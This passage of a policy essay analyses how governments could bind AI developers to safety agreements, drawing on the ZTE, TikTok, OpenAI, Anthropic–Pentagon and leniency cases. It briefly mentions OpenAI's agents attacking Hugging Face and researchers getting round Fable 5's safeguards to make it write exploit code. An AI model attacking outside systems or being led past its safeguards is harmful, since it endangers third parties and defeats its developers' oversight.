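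Microsoft is also a poor choice of enforcer. It owns part of G42 and sells services with it, so publicly accusing G42 would damage Microsoft's own investment. The unions that enforced the Bangladesh Accord had no stake in the brands.

The stronger pressure on G42 comes from the US government, which decides whether it gets the chips. OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI Deal With UAE's G42 at Risk Over National Security Fears* reported that officials had doubts about relying on the two companies, which could not get the technology they needed without those officials' support. The partnership survived, and a G42 subsidiary and Microsoft later agreed to build a cloud system for Abu Dhabi's government, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42*. In November 2025, Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips directly to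 G42. No penalty or arbitration is publicly known. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell from this record whether G42 complied fully or Microsoft chose to overlook breaches.

The arrangement is useful because chips can arrive in batches. A government that licenses 10,000 chips every six months, and inspects the last batch before approving the next, needs no deposit because it can always withhold the next delivery if the developer cheats. This method could suit the bargain discussed earlier, in which a Chinese developer accepts inspections in return for a legal supply of chips, but it gets weaker as the developer accumulates chips or finds another supplier.

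### Foreign investment and TikTok

The United States has a formal test for such agreements. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, can let a foreign company buy an American business on condition that it signs a national security agreement. The former CFIUS negotiator who criticised the loose verbs of the White House accord explained in Homeland Security News Wire that the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

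CFIUS has to apply the test before it signs an agreement. A promise fails if nobody could check whether it was kept, even if keeping it would solve the problem. CFIUS can also fine companies that break their agreements. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to data.

The longest and best-known failure to meet the test concerned TikTok. In 2019 CFIUS began to review an acquisition that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had made two years earlier. The government feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or to influence what they saw. By August 2022 ByteDance had offered a draft agreement of about 90 pages, with these main terms:

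- A separate American subsidiary, with directors whom the government approved, would control US users' data.
- Oracle, an American software company, would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code.
- Outside auditors and monitors would check compliance.
- The government could have TikTok shut down in the United States if ByteDance broke certain terms.

ByteDance says it spent more than $2 billion putting parts of the plan into practice. On paper, its offer went further than ZTE's settlement because it included a shutdown switch, which few companies volunteer to accept. The government rejected the offer and told ByteDance in 2023 that it would have to sell TikTok.

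The Justice Department later explained the decision in court. Officials did not trust ByteDance to comply, and did not believe that they or Oracle would catch it if it cheated. The power to shut TikTok down would be of little use if nobody could detect a violation. The source code had about two billion lines and changed constantly, and the department said Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years. TikTok's recommendation system would also still have depended on engineers in China.

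ByteDance disputed this and argued that the government had stopped negotiating seriously before reaching a conclusion. But Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20%.

A frontier model would be harder to inspect than TikTok's code, because engineers can read code. A developer that gave a regulator full access to its model's weights would therefore reveal less than it seemed to. Inspectors would learn more by watching how the company trains and uses the model, as in the audits described earlier. Forcing a sale is also a poor substitute here, because it can remove a foreign owner but doesn't address carelessness at a domestic company.

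### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

OpenAI is the only leading developer known to have signed a detailed, legally binding agreement with a government about who controls its safety decisions. It was founded as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business into a company that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

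Both officials agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for about 20 undertakings. The most important undertakings in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concern safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

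Other terms help California monitor OpenAI. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. If the office needs experts to review such a change, the nonprofit pays for them.

The agreement is easier to enforce than any pledge to the White House because the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes and neither side can end the agreement alone. But it includes no deposit, fixed penalty or resident monitor, and members of the public cannot enforce it. It also leaves a large gap, because the nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can decide to give up. The 21 days would give California time to go to court, but not a veto.

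Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, reviewed 20 undertakings in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumed compliance with eight more, saw possible breaches of three, and gave a mixed verdict or none on the other four. Even these critics of the company found no certain breach, but they had almost no public information about the eight terms on which they presumed compliance, and they could not check the contract that gives the safety committee its power over the company.

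The committee has made at least some use of that power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for models to be delayed twice and met no resistance. It already had this authority before the agreement with California, so the delays might have happened anyway. It isn't known whether the committee knew about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The campaign found no evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

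OpenAI kept the commitment that was easiest to check. It had a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both boards.

Neither attorney general is publicly known to have asked a court to enforce the undertakings. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reported that a coalition of more than 50 organisations urged California in May 2026 to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When Rob Bonta sued in November, he brought his claims under competition and nuisance law. The agreement allowed this because it reserves all of the state's other rights. He may have preferred the competition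 law because it sets a penalty for each violation, while the agreement sets none.

The lawsuit also exposes a weakness in the terms on sharing information. OpenAI had promised to keep California Attorney General Bonta's office informed about "its operations and progress towards its mission", but a year later he was relying on subpoenas. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had said in October that it would provide information about the attack and its response, IBTimes UK reported. An agreement that listed the records OpenAI must hand over after an incident, with a deadline and a daily charge for lateness, would have left less room for dispute.

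### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Source of bargaining power | What the company could lose | Who checks | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Its need for American parts | A $400 million deposit, then its suppliers | Monitors chosen by the US government | No known forfeiture |
| Bangladesh Accord, 2013 | Public anger after Rana Plaza | An arbitration award enforceable in most countries | Independent engineers, with published results | Two cases, both settled; about 85% of hazards fixed by 2018 |
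| G42 and Microsoft, 2024 | G42's need for American chips | Future chips and undisclosed penalties | Not public | No known penalty |
| TikTok's draft, 2022 | The government's power to force a sale | Its American business | Oracle and outside auditors | Rejected as impossible to verify |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its need for approval to restructure | Nothing fixed; a court could order it to comply | Two attorneys general, through meetings and notices | No known enforcement of the agreement itself |

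The US government kept its bargaining power over ZTE after signing, because ZTE still needs American parts and the government can renew its threat at any time. California and Delaware had the most bargaining power over OpenAI before its restructuring went through, and gave it up when they agreed not to object. They could have kept some of it by approving the restructuring in stages, or by asking for a deposit while OpenAI still needed their consent.

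### Developers that are hard to punish

A regulator may be afraid to cut off a developer that its own economy depends on. The *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI" (2026) reported that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI, but he sought penalties and a court order rather than the company's closure.

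The ZTE ban shows the danger of relying on one very large threat. An agreement with a valuable developer should include smaller penalties that spare its customers. Suppose Tarn supplies hundreds of hospitals. Its agreement could require it to forfeit $50 million for a first breach and delay its next model by sixty days for a second. The hospitals could keep using the current model during the delay. If a thirty-day delay costs Tarn $200 million, sixty days would cost about $400 million, as much as ZTE's whole deposit.

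Brack, the unlicensed developer, has the opposite problem. Nobody would miss it, but it owns almost nothing that a regulator could take, so somebody else would have to guarantee its promises. A bank or an investor could agree to pay the regulator $50 million if an arbitrator found a breach. To protect its money, the guarantor would probably watch Brack closely and might demand a say in how it was run. If nobody was willing to do this, the regulator would have good reason not to rely on Brack's promises either.

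A supplier can also keep some control by renting chips to a group like Brack instead of selling them. If Brack breaks the agreement, the supplier can end the rental within hours, whereas chips in Brack's own building would keep working. Ending the rental doesn't help once Brack has trained a model and copied the weights elsewhere.

Deposits fail when a breach is valuable enough. Suppose a forbidden training run would give Tarn a lead worth $20 billion, and inspectors would catch it half the time. By the earlier calculation, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion even if inspectors never penalised an honest company by mistake. That is about four-fifths of OpenAI's current annual revenue, and OpenAI is losing money. If Tarn could borrow the full amount at 5% and the deposit earned nothing, it would pay $2 billion a year in interest even if it kept the agreement.

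When a breach is worth that much, no later punishment would be large enough, so the agreement has to prevent it. The company that runs Tarn's data centre could refuse to assign more than an agreed number of chips to one job without an auditor's approval. Tarn could also encrypt a dangerous model's weights and split the key with an outside custodian, so that neither could run the model alone. OpenAI's safety committee is a weaker check of this kind. It can halt a release, but it relies on the company's own employees to keep it informed and to carry out the order.

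These controls would not stop a run on hidden computers. They would also slow legitimate work, so a developer would want something valuable in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips.

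## Whether a developer can rely on the state's promises

A government that offers a developer a guaranteed supply of chips, a reduced fine, a licence, a contract, or an assurance that rivals will face the same rules may later change its mind. A developer that doubts the offer has little reason to stop training or disclose anything.

### Why the promise weakens once the developer has acted

Suppose Brack, the unlicensed developer, is still undiscovered and is considering confessing. The regulator offers to cut the fine from $50 million to $5 million if Brack confesses. Once Brack has done so, the regulator has its evidence and could demand the full fine anyway, or accept the $5 million and then ask for two more years of inspections.

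Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used patents as an example in 1977. A government wants inventors to expect patents, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely.

Whether Brack should confess depends on how much it trusts the regulator. Let h be the chance that the regulator keeps its word. If Brack confesses, it can expect to pay 5h + 50(1 − h) = 50 − 45h million dollars. If it hides and has a 40% chance of being caught, it can expect to pay $20 million. Leaving aside the value of the model, Brack should confess only if h is above two-thirds. If the chance of being caught were 70%, h would only need to be above one-third. Developers therefore need less trust in a regulator that is better at catching them.

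A regulator also has a reputation to protect, because other developers will hear how it treated Brack. But the official who breaks the promise may have left by the time another developer refuses to confess as a result. A new government may even gain votes by abandoning its predecessor's bargains. If each election has a 25% chance of producing a government that would drop a promise, the promise has about a 56% chance of surviving two elections.

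### Anthropic's limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed some uses it forbids ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force.

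In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new military platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

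On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

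Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The government's main reason was that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a four-page memorandum, a Pentagon official added that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. The request for a role in approvals seems to have been Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its two limits if the Pentagon called. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei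 about a new contract and said they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and shown no evidence that Anthropic could access a model already on military systems.

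The appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed about the other statute. It refused to suspend the designation under that statute in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. What mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

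| Measure against Anthropic | Legal basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies must stop using its products | The president's directive | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Military contractors may not do any business with it | Hegseth's announcement | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Exclusion from national security systems | A 2010 procurement law | Unlawful (California, August) |
| Exclusion from Pentagon purchases, including through contractors | A 2018 supply-chain law | Lawful (Washington, September) |

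Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

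The Pentagon was entitled to ask for new terms, and Lin accepted that it may choose its own suppliers. Its concern about depending on one supplier is also fair. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that Lin had underrated the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is an argument for replacing Anthropic, but Hegseth went much further and tried to cut it off from companies such as cloud providers, which also do business unrelated to the military. Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

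The government a developer bargains with may be its customer, its regulator and the licensor of its exports, so if the two fall out over a contract, officials can retaliate in one of the other roles. Courts limited the retaliation against Anthropic, but the first ruling took a month and the company's exclusion from Pentagon work still stands. Under the September ruling, a developer that promised another government to build certain refusals into its models could lose American military work by keeping that promise, even if its motives were good.

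### The order suspending Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their software. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

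The government said it feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

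The department told Anthropic in a confidential letter that it now needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed this. Giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even on American soil, but someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also cited a regulation on military intelligence in a few named countries, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. The department's best argument is probably the risk that foreign developers would distill the model.

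No court settled the question before the order ended. On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic has also publicly said it will give officials early access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for their tests.

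Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised much less. His letter, as quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane, reserves the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He needs some such power, because someone might find a far worse flaw next month and the government should be free to respond. But "circumstances" could also include a dispute over an unrelated contract. Lutnick could have reserved the right to respond only to new evidence about the models' safety, and promised to explain that evidence to Anthropic within a few days.

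### The order against Rytr

The FTC reversed itself in the other direction in December 2025, in a case against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to post fake reviews. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service for writing reviews, and the FTC made the order final in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against it.

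A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside. It said that the original complaint had not met the statute's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. President Trump had directed the FTC, in his AI Action Plan, to look for such orders. The head of the FTC's consumer bureau argued that the law does not condemn a tool merely because someone might misuse it. That is a respectable legal view, and Ferguson already held it when he lacked the votes to act on it.

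Rytr presumably had no objection, but a competitor that had dropped its own review-writing tool because it expected the FTC to hold everyone to the same rule would have lost sales for nothing. Frontier developers are in the same position whenever they accept a limit because the government says their rivals will face it too.

The FTC can also reopen an order to make it stricter, so a developer that accepts one cannot assume that its terms are fixed. In 2023 the FTC proposed new limits on Meta's use of young people's data, three years after finalising the settlement in which the company paid $5 billion. The FTC said Meta had broken the settlement, which Meta denied.

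### Making the promise harder to withdraw

A statute is more durable than an official's assurance, because repealing it usually takes a vote of the legislature. But a statute helps a developer only if it limits what officials may do. The Commerce Department based its order against Fable on a statute so broadly worded that Anthropic could not have predicted the order from reading it.

A legislature can also undo the state's promises by changing the law. In the 1980s American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. Compensation after seven years or more is better than nothing, but a developer that gave up its lead in exchange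 for a promise would probably have lost the race by then.

A judge's approval adds a different protection, since a government that wants to change a court order must normally persuade the judge that circumstances have changed. But the approval has to come quickly. The Justice Department agreed on police reforms with Louisville and Minneapolis in the last weeks of the Biden administration, then withdrew in May 2025, before either judge had approved them. Its new leaders said such agreements took control of policing away from local communities. Even after approval, both parties can together ask the judge to end the order, so it protects a developer's reduced fine better than it protects the developer's rivals or the public.

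Carrying out the promises in stages reduces what either side can lose. Brack could first stop training and split the key to its model's files with an outside custodian. The regulator would then sign an agreement reducing the fine, and Brack would delete the files only after a judge approved it. If the regulator backed out halfway, Brack would still have its model. The stages must be short, because every week of idle chips costs Brack $14 million unless it can cancel the rental.

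Information is harder to exchange this way, because the regulator cannot forget what Brack has told it. Brack's lawyer could start by describing the case without naming Brack. The regulator could also agree in writing that, if the talks fail, it will not use what it learned in them.

A third party can guarantee a state's promise if the state has given it money or power to do so. Investment treaties, for example, let foreign companies take a government to arbitration. In 2007, Spain attracted investors to solar power by guaranteeing generous payments, then cut the payments after the financial crisis, saying its electricity system was deep in debt. Arbitrators have awarded the investors more than €1.5 billion, but Spain has resisted paying nearly all of it. A guarantor that already holds what the state promised is much safer. If a developer's reward is access to chips, a cloud company could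 reserve them under a contract the government approved in advance. Even then, the government could block delivery with a new export order.

### Leniency for companies that confess

The best-developed promise of this kind comes from competition law. Members of a cartel, a group of companies that secretly fix prices, know that confessing could ruin them. The US Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978, but for years it kept so much discretion that only about one company a year applied. In 1993 it published firmer rules:

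- The first company to report a cartel escapes prosecution automatically if no investigation has begun, and may still qualify afterwards.
- Employees who admit their part and cooperate are protected too.
- The company must stop, tell everything it knows and compensate victims where possible.
- A company that forced others into the cartel, or clearly led it, does not qualify.

Applications rose to more than one a month. A company can also reserve its place in the queue, with what is called a marker, while it investigates itself. Being first can save a company a very large sum. In 2016 the European Commission, which has a similar programme, fined a group of truck makers nearly €3 billion. MAN, which had reported the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about €1.2 billion.

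The programme has also survived an attempt by the government to withdraw a promise. Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, confessed and signed a leniency agreement in January 2003. The Justice Department cancelled it the following year, saying that the company had continued to collude after discovering the cartel. An appeals court would not stop the department from bringing charges, so Stolt-Nielsen could rely on the agreement only after it was indicted. In 2007, after more than three years of litigation, a judge found that the company had kept its side of the agreement and dismissed the indictment. A better programme would let a judge decide whether the applicant had broken the agreement before prosecutors could file charges.

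Companies that confessed to price-fixing could still owe their customers triple damages. In 2004 the US Congress limited the damages to actual losses for leniency applicants that help the victims sue. Prosecutors could not have promised that limit on their own, which is a good reason to put an AI leniency programme in a statute.

### A programme for unlicensed developers

No AI regulator is known to run a comparable programme. A programme for unlicensed training could borrow most of these rules, but it would lack the fear that makes cartel leniency work, which is each member's fear that another will confess first. Brack may have no partner. The regulator could create a similar fear by offering immunity to the first supplier, landlord or engineer who reports an illegal run. Brack rents from ten sites, so at least ten landlords could report it.

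Without leniency, a developer that has already broken the rule has a strong reason to keep hiding, and the regulator may learn about its model only after an accident. The objection is that leniency rewards developers for staying unlicensed. Licensed companies paid for their tests and waited for permission, while Brack did neither and now faces a lighter penalty. Others may copy it, planning to confess if the regulator gets close to finding them.

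Either argument can be right, depending on how much a developer must pay when it confesses. Suppose Brack saved $8 million by not getting a licence. If confessing costs only $5 million, breaking the rule and confessing is cheaper than obeying it, so the objection succeeds. The payment should therefore be more than $8 million but less than Brack can expect to pay if it hides, which is $20 million if it has a 40% chance of being caught. Any payment in that range would work if Brack trusted the regulator completely. If the payment were $10 million, Brack would confess if it thought the regulator was at least 75% likely to keep its word.

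If the chance of being caught were only 10%, hiding would cost $5 million on average, and any payment would be either too low to deter the next developer or too high to attract this one. The regulator would first have to get better at finding illegal runs, or the legislature would have to raise the fine.

These sums ignore the model, which may be worth far more than the fine. A developer would confess and pay $10 million if it could keep a model worth $1 billion. The programme should require the developer to delete the model, or at least to lock it away until it has passed the tests a licensed developer would have faced. Brack should then apply for a licence on the same terms as everyone else. These conditions make confession less attractive to the developers with the best models, whom a regulator most wants to hear from, and I see no level of fine that would solve this problem.

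 Better detection helps here too, because a developer that expects to lose the model anyway gives up less by confessing.

The terms should also get worse with time. The US tax authority ran a series of programmes for people with secret foreign accounts, and charged a penalty of 20% of the hidden assets in 2009, 25% in 2011 and 27.5% from 2012. People already under investigation could not join. More than 56,000 taxpayers came forward and paid over $11 billion before the last programme closed in 2018. Many did so because Swiss banks had begun to hand over names, so the lenient terms and the risk of detection both contributed.

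Some evidence suggests that leniency need not encourage offending. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009 that the Justice Department discovered more cartels at first after the 1993 reform, then fewer than it had before. This pattern would fit leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that remained hidden, and price-fixers may respond to incentives differently from people who believe they are about to build the most valuable technology in history.

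A leniency rule published in a statute would be the most useful of these devices for a developer like Brack, because Brack could read the terms before revealing itself. Brack should then ask for the prosecutor's signature and a judge's approval before deleting anything. A private assurance from a friendly official would offer very little protection, because that official could lose the next election or be overruled by a colleague.

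The state can safely make some of these promises permanent. A reduced fine for a training run that has already ended costs the public only money, so a regulator can give up the right to reconsider it unless Brack lied. A licence to train the next model should remain open to suspension, because the regulator may later learn that the model is dangerous. For the licence, the regulator should promise Brack only a fair procedure, with published grounds for suspension, written reasons and a quick appeal.
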